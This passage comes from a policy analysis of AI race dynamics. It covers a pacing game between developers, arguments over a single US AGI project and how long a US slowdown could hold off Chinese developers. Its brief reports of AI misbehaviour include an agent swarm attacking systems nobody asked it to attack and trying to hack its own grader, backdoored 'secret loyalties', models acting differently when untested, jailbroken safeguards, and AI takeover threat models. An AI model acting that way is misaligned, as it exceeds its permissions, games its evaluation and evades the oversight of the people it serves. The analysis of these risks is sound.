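In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single choice and can't react to what the others do, but real developers can watch one another and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when this lets two profit-maximising firms slow down without government help. The paper appeared in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace the frontier.

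Each firm in the model continuously chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold marks how much capability existing safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a chance of disaster that rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the leader gets further past the threshold. The risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

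A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β a year.

Suppose both firms start level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace, meaning that both advance at speed *g*, they run no risk and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). If both race, their profits grow faster but may end at any time. With a discount rate *r*, the present value of each course, per dollar of current annual profit, is:

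Pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

Racing: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Here λ is the effective hazard. The true danger may grow as the race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant yearly hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable. Comparing the two values gives the condition under which joint pacing pays:

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If safety advances half as fast as capability can (*g* = 0.5), and α − β is 0.2 a year, the cutoff is 10 percent a year. Whether racing can also persist depends on a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. The table adds the assumption that α is 0.6 and β is 0.4.

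| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 10% a year | Only racing |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | 10% to 30% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 30% a year | Only pacing |

Fear of disaster can therefore make selfish firms slow down, but in this example only when the risk is very high. At a constant hazard of 9 percent a year, both firms would race even though the chance of disaster within ten years is 59 percent. They accept this risk because a disaster would cost them only their future profits.

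In the middle range, both firms would prefer pacing but may be stuck in a race. If one firm slows down alone, its rival keeps going, so the firm gets a short period of safety but loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down alone earns about 1.5 percent less than one that races from the start.

A merger would solve this problem, since a single owner could choose the better course. But below the lower cutoff, a profit-seeking owner would still want to race if the merged company's profits grew as the two firms' profits had. Only an owner who cared about other people's losses would slow down. Suppose the discount rate is 25 percent and the owner counts a loss to the public of 100 times the company's annual profit at the time of the disaster. The cutoff then falls from 10 percent a year to about 0.6 percent. The case for public ownership is strongest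 here, provided the government does count those losses. A private owner would behave the same way if the law made it pay for them, but no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

Pacing in this model does not preserve anyone's lead. A firm that is behind races until it draws level, and both firms pace only after that. The leader may advance a little further, but eventually it stops and waits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, Washington would have to wait for China to catch up, which any president would find hard to defend. The length of the wait would depend partly on how much China gains from copying.

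Pacing can also start too late. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader would lose years of growth waiting for safety to catch up, and the danger would remain during that time. The leader then prefers to race permanently. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In the example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the cutoff from 10 to 4 percent a year.

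The result that should most trouble supporters of a patient public developer is that such a developer may be able to go slowly safely only if it can speed up and its rivals can see that. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other breaks away. A developer that would go slowly whatever happened could not make that threat. With a constant hazard, its rival would gain by racing ahead unless the hazard was at least (1 − *g*)α, or 30 percent a year in the example. A developer willing to race in response could keep its rival pacing at any hazard above 10 percent.

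Threats deter cheating only if rivals can detect it. AI developers often use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this delay makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that secretly races during a delay of *L* years gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react. With the example's numbers and a discount rate of 25 percent, firms can keep pacing with a delay of up to about 20 months if the hazard is 15 percent a year, but only up to about four months if it is 11 percent.

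Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working in each company, such as staff from the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowing more about rivals increases risk, because the teams in their model can respond only by cutting safety. If developers can also respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint themselves, knowing more about the rival can make them safer. Learning a rival's speed probably helps most before any developer has gained a large advantage.

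### Competing to be safer

Rivalry also gives developers some reasons to be careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes several. Developers have an incentive to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their competitors. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

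Mutual checking is probably the most valuable of these. A rival lab has the equipment and expertise to find a flaw that a regulator would miss, and it profits from announcing the flaw. Mutual checking also exposes some of the secret progress that makes pacing difficult. A single project would have to pay its own critics and would have some power over their careers.

The other incentives are weaker. Customers can't easily tell whether a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, and published research may do more for a company's image than for its conduct. Companies' own policies also show pressure to be less cautious. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

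Forethought does not claim to know whether competition does more good than harm. It argues that a merger should be compared with well-regulated competition, not with the worst kind of race. If regulation can stop companies from skipping tests, a merger removes less danger than it seems to. Some rivalry would also remain within a single project, because its teams would compete with one another.

### What a monopoly would add to the danger

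A public monopoly would give the people in charge of it unusual power. They would control the country's only frontier AI, along with the chips and researchers now divided among several companies.

Competing companies have to sell access to their best systems to keep up, whereas a monopoly could keep its strongest models for itself. Forethought expects this would leave the rest of the world with worse AI services and therefore much less able to resist. The project would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, if only because a president can deal with a limited number of developers. A company that now has some independence from the White House would become part of it.

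The loss of outside experts matters most if an insider abuses the project. Forethought is especially worried about secret loyalties, in which someone trains an AI to serve a particular person or group while it appears to behave normally. Detecting this in a very capable model would take experts. If nearly all of them worked for the project, few people could check independently, and those who suspected something would have to accuse their employer. Military and police forces that relied on the compromised AI could then help a small group seize power.

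Political control could take milder forms. Politicians do not always want a public firm to maximise welfare, and Poyago-Theotoky describes research on how a government can set the firm a different goal to hide its real aims and carry out unpopular programmes. A government that ran the only frontier developer could influence its models' answers about an election or a failed policy. Private owners also have political opinions, but when several companies offer models, no single owner controls them all, and a user who doubts one answer can check it against another company's model.

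The effect on model theft is harder to judge. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and more money and government help to do it. But it would be a more attractive target, and if it were large enough, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Forethought thinks the trained models would be harder to steal, but that foreign governments would put more effort into stealing them.

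Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though it calls the overall question very unclear. It expects centralisation to bring only small benefits, partly because China would probably speed up in response. It also puts the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals at less than 10 percent.

Whether a merger is worthwhile may depend on that last estimate. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth and add 3 percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of a takeover starts at 10 percent, the merger removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, so it does more harm than good. If it starts at 30 percent, the merger removes 6 points and adds 3, so it is worthwhile. People who agree about how governments behave can therefore disagree about a merger if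 they have different views of how hard AI is to control.

Most of Forethought's argument applies to any single project, whoever owns it. A private consortium of all the developers would concentrate power in much the same way, but it would answer to shareholders instead of voters. A public option would largely avoid this concentration of power, but it would not change the race.

### Safeguards for a single project

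Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development, but sets out how a government project could guard against accidents. One advantage is that a single project can set one list of dangerous capabilities that would trigger a pause, without worrying that a domestic competitor with looser limits will overtake it.

Under this plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately by contacting one designated person. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior officials. The employee might have to explain the decision in writing to internal auditors and risk monitors within an hour, and the project's board would have the final say on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. A spy or disgruntled employee could abuse this power, but a false alarm would probably delay the run by only an hour or so.

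The project would also have to stop before and after the main phase of training, before staff used the model internally, and before the model got access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. Going ahead would require more than a simple majority of the board. These rules would build in the patience that supporters want from a public developer. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody may be able to make a watertight case for a very advanced model, and concludes that long pauses are likely.

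The board would be made up of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it legal powers. Hastings-Woodhouse's main example is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It can only make recommendations, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage but have no say in whether to proceed, so that people who wanted to continue could not adjust the estimates. Employees could raise objections anonymously through a representative, as staff at America's nuclear regulator can.

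These measures address accidents much better than abuse of power, which Hastings-Woodhouse explicitly leaves aside. To limit such abuse, Forethought suggests that the project might only train models and test their safety, then let many private companies adapt and sell systems nearly as good as its best one. It also suggests that the law could forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. Sharing the models would give outsiders more power and more chance to find faults. It would also make the project's work easier to copy, including for foreign developers, which would shrink the lead that lets it be patient.

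Forethought itself objects that a government can reverse all of this. A company has to sell access to survive, but a public monopoly would sell it only as long as the rules required. It is unclear who could make the project obey those rules once it had far more capable AI than anyone else. The nuclear model has a similar weakness, because the president would nominate the board meant to restrain a project under the president's control, and a compliant Senate might confirm members who would never vote to stop it.

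## How much time a slowdown gains when foreign firms keep going

If the United States slowed its own developers and China's kept going, the Chinese developers would eventually catch up, but the slowdown would gain some time because they would start from behind. The amount of time depends mainly on the size of the American lead and on how much Chinese developers rely on American work.

### The catch-up calculation

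Suppose American developers have a lead of *L* months. A single public body takes over all of them and lowers their pace from 1, meaning full speed, to *s*. The best foreign developer continues at a pace of 1. The gap shrinks by 1 − *s* months in every month, so the foreign developer catches up after:

*L* / (1 − *s*) months

Each month of slowdown also delays the frontier by 1 − *s* months. By the time the follower catches up, these delays add up to *L*.

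Suppose a public developer has an eight-month lead and works at half pace. The foreign developer catches up after 16 months. In that time the public developer makes eight months of progress instead of 16, so the most capable AI in the world arrives eight months later than it would have at full pace.

The pace *s* doesn't affect the total delay. A complete halt would also gain eight months and use up the lead in eight months, while a developer working at three-quarters speed would gain the same eight months over 32 months. The government can choose how quickly to use up the lead, but it can't gain more than eight months. This remains true if AI progress speeds up, as long as the foreign developer would follow the same path eight months later.

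The result changes if the follower depends on the leader. The copying share, *k*, is the fraction of the follower's pace that comes from the leader's own advances. When the leader slows to *s*, the follower's pace drops to 1 − *k*(1 − *s*). The gap then closes more slowly, and the two results become:

Catch-up time: *L* / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *k*))

Delay at that point: *L* / (1 − *k*)

With a copying share of one half, the foreign developer in the example works at three-quarters speed and catches up after 32 months. By then, the frontier is 16 months behind where it would have been without the slowdown.

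That is probably too generous, because the formula assumes that the follower slows down as soon as the leader does. A developer that is eight months behind still has eight months of existing American work to copy. Suppose it continues at full speed until it has used that work, and slows only when it reaches the advances the leader made at half pace. After eight months the gap is four months, which takes another 16 months to close. The foreign developer catches up after 24 months, when the frontier is 12 months behind where it would have been without the slowdown. Under this assumption, a complete halt would gain only eight months, since the follower could catch up using work that already existed.

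Once the foreign developer catches up, it sets the frontier. If it never depended on copying, the delay stays at eight months however slowly the public developer works, and the public developer falls another six months behind for every year it spends at half pace. If the foreign developer did depend on copying, it may slow down once it has nobody ahead to copy, and the delay would keep growing.

The United States could also return to full speed before it lost the lead. If it kept three months of its lead in reserve, the slowdown would gain five months without copying, or ten with a copying share of one half under the simpler formula. It would need to keep its chips and researchers ready during the slowdown. According to Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing, this would also help because rivals have less reason to race a developer that can speed up.

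The foreign developer's pace matters as much as copying. If a chip shortage held that developer to 80% of the full American pace, an American developer working at half speed would take about 27 months to lose an eight-month lead, and the slowdown would gain about 13 months. At 50%, the foreign developer would never catch up. The calculation also assumes that every American developer slows down, which a public option working alongside private labs could not achieve.

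### How far behind Chinese developers are

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by giving them the same tests and finding how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese score. This lead is based on past American progress, so it is the right figure for calculating how much time a slowdown gains only if Chinese firms can make the same progress as quickly as American firms did.

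Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the leading US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In the spring of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months, shorter than CAISI's estimate because the two used different tests. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 got 97 percent of the problems right and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got all of them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and a developer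 can't easily train a model for a test it has never seen.

Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in performance rather than time. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a 2.7 percent performance gap between the best American and Chinese models, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives about 3 percent. When two models score near the maximum, a small difference in points can represent many months of progress.

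In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that the US lead in AI was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other interfaces. In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, whose report on the model is titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

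British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 gained it in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. These tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, but hacking matters more than web design to attackers who want to hurt people.

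Other estimates lie between these extremes. According to The Decoder, the British institute had earlier put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Most of the evidence up to the summer therefore fits a Chinese lag of four to eight months. All of it concerns released models, and the gap between systems developers use internally could be larger or smaller.

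### Chips

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that Chinese labs have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but that a shortage of compute holds them back. A lab with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments, which also helps it discover better methods. As AI takes over more of the research, a lead in chips should turn into a lead in methods even faster.

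China can't yet make enough chips of its own. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits and can't make fast memory chips in large numbers.

Anthropic attributes the small gap in model quality to two ways around American export controls. Chinese labs use American chips smuggled into China or rented from data centres abroad, and they train their models on the answers of American models. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both. The company competes with these labs and would benefit commercially from the rules it recommends, but some of its evidence is easy to check. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro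 and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data also suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips through Malaysia.

A rough calculation makes the range of 12 to 24 months plausible. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The largest training runs grow fourfold each year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If compute alone set the gap, Chinese models would be that far behind. They are only four to eight months behind, so they must be making up much of the difference through copying, clever engineering or chips that the comparison misses. The 20-month estimate is loose because the spending comparison includes compute for serving customers as well as for training,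 and leaves out richer Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, issued a rule on remote access to advanced computing that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it sells "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to KIberblick's German report *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, and Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3.

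Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. If it lost all its computing power abroad, it would expect to need a year or more for each one, according to unnamed insiders in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's pace would fall by at least half. American developers could then work at half speed without losing their lead over Moonshot.

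That is the best case for American policy. The rule requires licences but does not ban the trade. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Its competitor Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips. The lead depends on the fastest foreign developer, so a rule that cripples Moonshot gains little time if another Chinese company can keep going.

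In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects to Anthropic's argument. Ding notes that Dario Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, whereas the company's paper now points to 2028. Ding thinks people in the field have always expected such AI to be two years away. If its effects on national power are a decade away, export controls look much worse, because China has time to build its own chip industry and escape later controls.

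Ding wrote this in May, and the point about timelines now looks weak. By September Amodei was reporting that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The concern about chips is still more convincing. Chip controls that slow China for two years could leave it less dependent on American suppliers afterwards, so a government that wanted to use the controls to gain time for a slowdown would have to start the slowdown soon.

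Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip tests, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. Ding cites Armstrong and colleagues' finding that adding teams to a race can sometimes reduce risk, but that finding concerns the number of teams rather than the size of the lead. In the same model, a leader that knows its rivals' capability takes more care the further ahead it is, which supports Anthropic's view. Ding's stronger argument is that stricter chip controls would make Chinese cooperation on safety harder to obtain.

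### Copying

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It saves compute because a developer can ask an American model a hard question once and reuse the answer many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's models. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

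An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. That volume shows that Moonshot wanted Claude's answers, but it doesn't show how much those answers improved Kimi K3.

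The delays of late 2026 give a better indication. Z.ai missed its November release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An insider told Reuters that this was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot's work had slowed for the same reason. If losing access to American models' answers slows these companies, their copying share is greater than zero. Nobody has measured it, though, and the one half in the example is only a placeholder.

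Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes. If only some American developers slow down, a Chinese follower can copy the others. The longer delay in the formula therefore requires that all the leading American developers slow down or that their models become harder to copy.

Preventing distillation also lengthens the lead but makes the follower less dependent on the leader from then on. Suppose better safeguards raised the lead from 8 months to 12 and cut the copying share from 0.5 to 0.2. The maximum delay would fall slightly, from 16 months to 15. The safeguards would still be useful, because the United States could rely less on its rivals continuing to need American work.

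Developers also copy published research and open-weight models, so a public lab that published its methods could withhold less from followers by slowing down. Copying can also help the United States, because American researchers can study and build on the open-weight models that Chinese developers release. A slow American developer might therefore not fall far behind even after losing the lead. That protection would disappear if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models. Anthropic saw signs of this in May, though Moonshot planned to make Kimi K3 open-weight two months later.

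### How much time safety work needs

Whether eight or 16 months would be enough depends on what safety researchers could do with them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Today's models can do both, so researchers can now study these behaviors.

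Amodei's urgency comes partly from an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

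*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is the AI Futures Project's response to a follow-up essay by Amodei. The forecasting group does not believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. It thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long", the group concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement.

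The table shows the most time a slowdown could gain with different leads, using the simpler copying formula.

| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Maximum delay without copying | Maximum delay if *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | DeepSeek's own tests | 2 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | Smallest gap Epoch AI found | 4 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | CAISI's estimate | 8 months | 16 months |
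| 14 months | Largest gap Epoch AI found | 14 months | 28 months |
| 24 months | Top of the range Anthropic hopes for | 24 months | 48 months |

If the US lead is eight months, as CAISI estimates, a slowdown could gain the one extra year Amodei wants only if the copying share were at least one third. Gaining two years would require a share of two thirds, and five years would require 87 percent. Each of these would use up the entire lead. A slowdown by the United States alone might therefore provide the time Amodei wants, under favourable assumptions, but it can't provide the time the AI Futures Project thinks is necessary.

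Amodei also says that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. That would happen only if foreign developers slowed down as much as American ones, either because they agreed to or because they lacked chips. Amodei calls for pursuing global coordination "to the extent this is possible". The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

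Neither side can show how long safety research will take. Amodei's estimate and the AI Futures Project's are both judgements about an unsolved problem. They are also for different goals, since a year might greatly reduce a risk without making it very small. Some of the necessary work is political, too. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would apply only after 18 months, which is longer than an eight-month delay.

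The value of a month of delay can depend on when it comes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that when development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it. This is a strong reason to go slowly at the most dangerous stage. If safety research needs models close to the dangerous ones, a government that used its lead over foreign firms too early would waste much of it. But the lead may shrink while the government waits to use it.

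### What losing the lead would cost

A foreign firm that took the lead might be less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. CAISI found that an older DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. In the hacking tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

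Anthropic's larger concern is political. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use leading AI to automate censorship and surveillance, and would have the first chance to use new hacking abilities against American power stations, hospitals and networks. Losing the lead would be far worse if the first country to build superhuman AI could dominate all the others, a position known in the field as a decisive strategic advantage.

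Those who expect such an advantage argue that AI able to do any intellectual job could replace most labour, including scientific research. A country that controlled this AI would pull ahead technologically and economically, and could then turn that lead into military power. If the AI also improved itself, a small lead might become an enormous one before anyone could respond. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, predicts that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival will be at stake.

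Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would be enough for a country to dominate its rivals. In their example, AI progress has numbered levels, and a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. Armies also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories take time to produce. Ding's historical research supports this doubt, since electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

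A large lead would also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the security of AI companies at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means a company can withstand the most determined attacks by a powerful state, so China might steal the best model. A country that feared permanent defeat might also sabotage or even bomb its rival's data centres, in which case moving further ahead could make an attack more likely.

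Most of these points can be used both for and against a slowdown. If a lead of a few months can't give the United States control over China, it wouldn't give China control over the United States either, so using the American lead for safety work becomes much less risky. But theft would also undermine the slowdown. If China stole the leading model on the first day, *L* would be close to zero and the slowdown would hardly delay the frontier, at least if China had enough chips to continue from there.

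Much therefore depends on how far AI can improve in a few months. If AI research became five times as fast, an eight-month gap between developers would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that better algorithms might help produce still better ones in this way, and call the question open. With recursive self-improvement already under way, it would be reckless to assume either that losing a lead is harmless or that the winner would control what it had built, and a country gains no advantage from superhuman AI it cannot control.

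Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also compare two countries' choices in a simple game. Each country gets 3 points if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The usual view gives each country 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because a race makes war and loss of control more likely. This makes restraint by both sides look better, but each country still scores higher by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. They say only the order of the numbers matters, and they are unsure whether a country should race if its opponent certainly will. They think the best reason not to race is that opponents might not race, and that a country's own choices can affect what its opponents do.

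## How foreign governments and firms respond to a public project

The catch-up calculation treated the foreign developer's pace as fixed, but a large American public project could change it. China's companies and government could carry on as before, speed up, merge their own developers, steal or sabotage American work, or agree to slow down too.

The table applies each response to the earlier example, in which the United States has an eight-month lead and its public developer works at half pace. The assumptions are made up, and the example leaves out copying.

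| Response | Assumption | Foreign developer catches up after | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Full pace | 16 months | 8 months |
| Speed up | 25% above full pace | 11 months | 5 months |
| Centralise | A merger halves the American lead, then full pace | 8 months | 4 months |
| Steal | Takes the leading model at the start | Immediately | None |
| Sabotage | Halts the American developer, works at full pace itself | 8 months | 8 months |
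| Slow down by agreement | Half pace | Never | Grows by six months a year |

A foreign developer does the most lasting damage by speeding up. If, after catching up, it keeps progressing 25 percent faster than before, the five-month delay disappears within another 21 months. After that, advances in the world's most capable AI come earlier than they would have if the United States had never slowed down.

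### How China steers its developers

China's AI developers are privately owned, but The Cairo Review describes a state that steers them in so many ways that it has little need to own them. Companies must register their models with the authorities, and the government also influences them through its purchases, its data rules and partnerships with state-owned companies. By this account, Chinese firms are more restrained than opponents of a slow public developer usually assume foreign competitors to be.

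The registration rules can delay a product for months. Baidu showed an early version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until the internet regulator had finished its rules and issued a licence, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Baidu could keep training models while it waited, so the rules held back its sales more than its research.

The Chinese state can influence pace more directly through compute. The agency that supervises China's largest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest more in computing centres, and the current five-year plan calls for the government to buy and lease computing power. Chinese developers are short of chips, so officials can speed up one developer and hold back another by deciding who may use these centres.

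A government takeover of AI labs in China could drive researchers away, as it could in the United States. China's developers also rely on commercial customers and the freedom to try different designs, and a law passed in 2025 reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider tougher measures if a vital lab resisted its guidance, a model caused a serious incident, or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. The "perhaps most important" trigger would be evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with different priorities. A successful American public project could provide that evidence. Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing and direct instructions, and seize a company only if those failed.

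### Whether Beijing wants to race

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China was racing to build AGI, and judged that the sceptic had the better case. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had called for work on AGI. But the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the party's newspaper later explained it in that sense. One ministry's AGI funding was for data centres with 1,024 chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

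There was also some evidence that China was pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek and Moonshot had both named it as their goal. The Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, though the money was also meant for robotics, new materials and much else.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concluded that China still did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they blame American companies and officials for most of the talk of a race. Their judgement covers only what China says and does in public, and a government that was racing might well hide it. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

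If they are right about Beijing, Chinese developers will still carry on, because Moonshot and its competitors have commercial reasons to hurry. But the Chinese state would not yet have done all it could to help them, so it could respond to an American project by helping them go much faster.

### Fable 5 and foreign customers

An American project could also benefit foreign developers, without any decision by their own governments, if American policy led customers to switch to them. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards but had given no evidence or details. According to public reports, Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad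 restrictions.

The Cairo Review expects the episode to push governments, companies and programmers outside the United States toward Chinese open-weight models. A customer who builds a product on an American model now has to worry that officials in Washington may withdraw it without explanation, which they cannot do to an open-weight model the customer has already downloaded.

This is plausible, but the essay supports it with reasoning, not usage figures. Even a rise in the use of Chinese models that summer would not confirm it, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and customers might have switched to it because it was cheap and good. A better test would be whether foreign customers left all American developers or only Anthropic, since switching to OpenAI would not have helped customers who feared government interference in general.

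Even if many customers switched, the effect on China's pace might be small. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers pays its developer nothing. Chinese developers would gain more from customers who paid to use models on the developers' servers, although serving those customers would use scarce chips.

A public monopoly could have a much larger effect than the restriction on Fable 5. If it replaced the private labs and kept its best models for government use, foreign customers would permanently need other suppliers. A public option would avoid this, because private American companies would still sell their models.

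### Centralising in turn

A single American project could either ease or intensify the race with China, according to Forethought. It could ease the race because merging the developers would pool their chips and speed up American progress, and a larger lead would make it easier for the United States to slow down later, at the most dangerous stage.

China might respond by merging its own developers, which would cancel some or all of the American gain in lead time. Berg and Ho's estimate implies that pooling American compute would bring the largest training runs forward by about a year. If progress depended on compute alone, an eight-month American lead would grow to 20 months. If a Chinese merger also brought China's training runs forward by a year, the lead would return to eight months.

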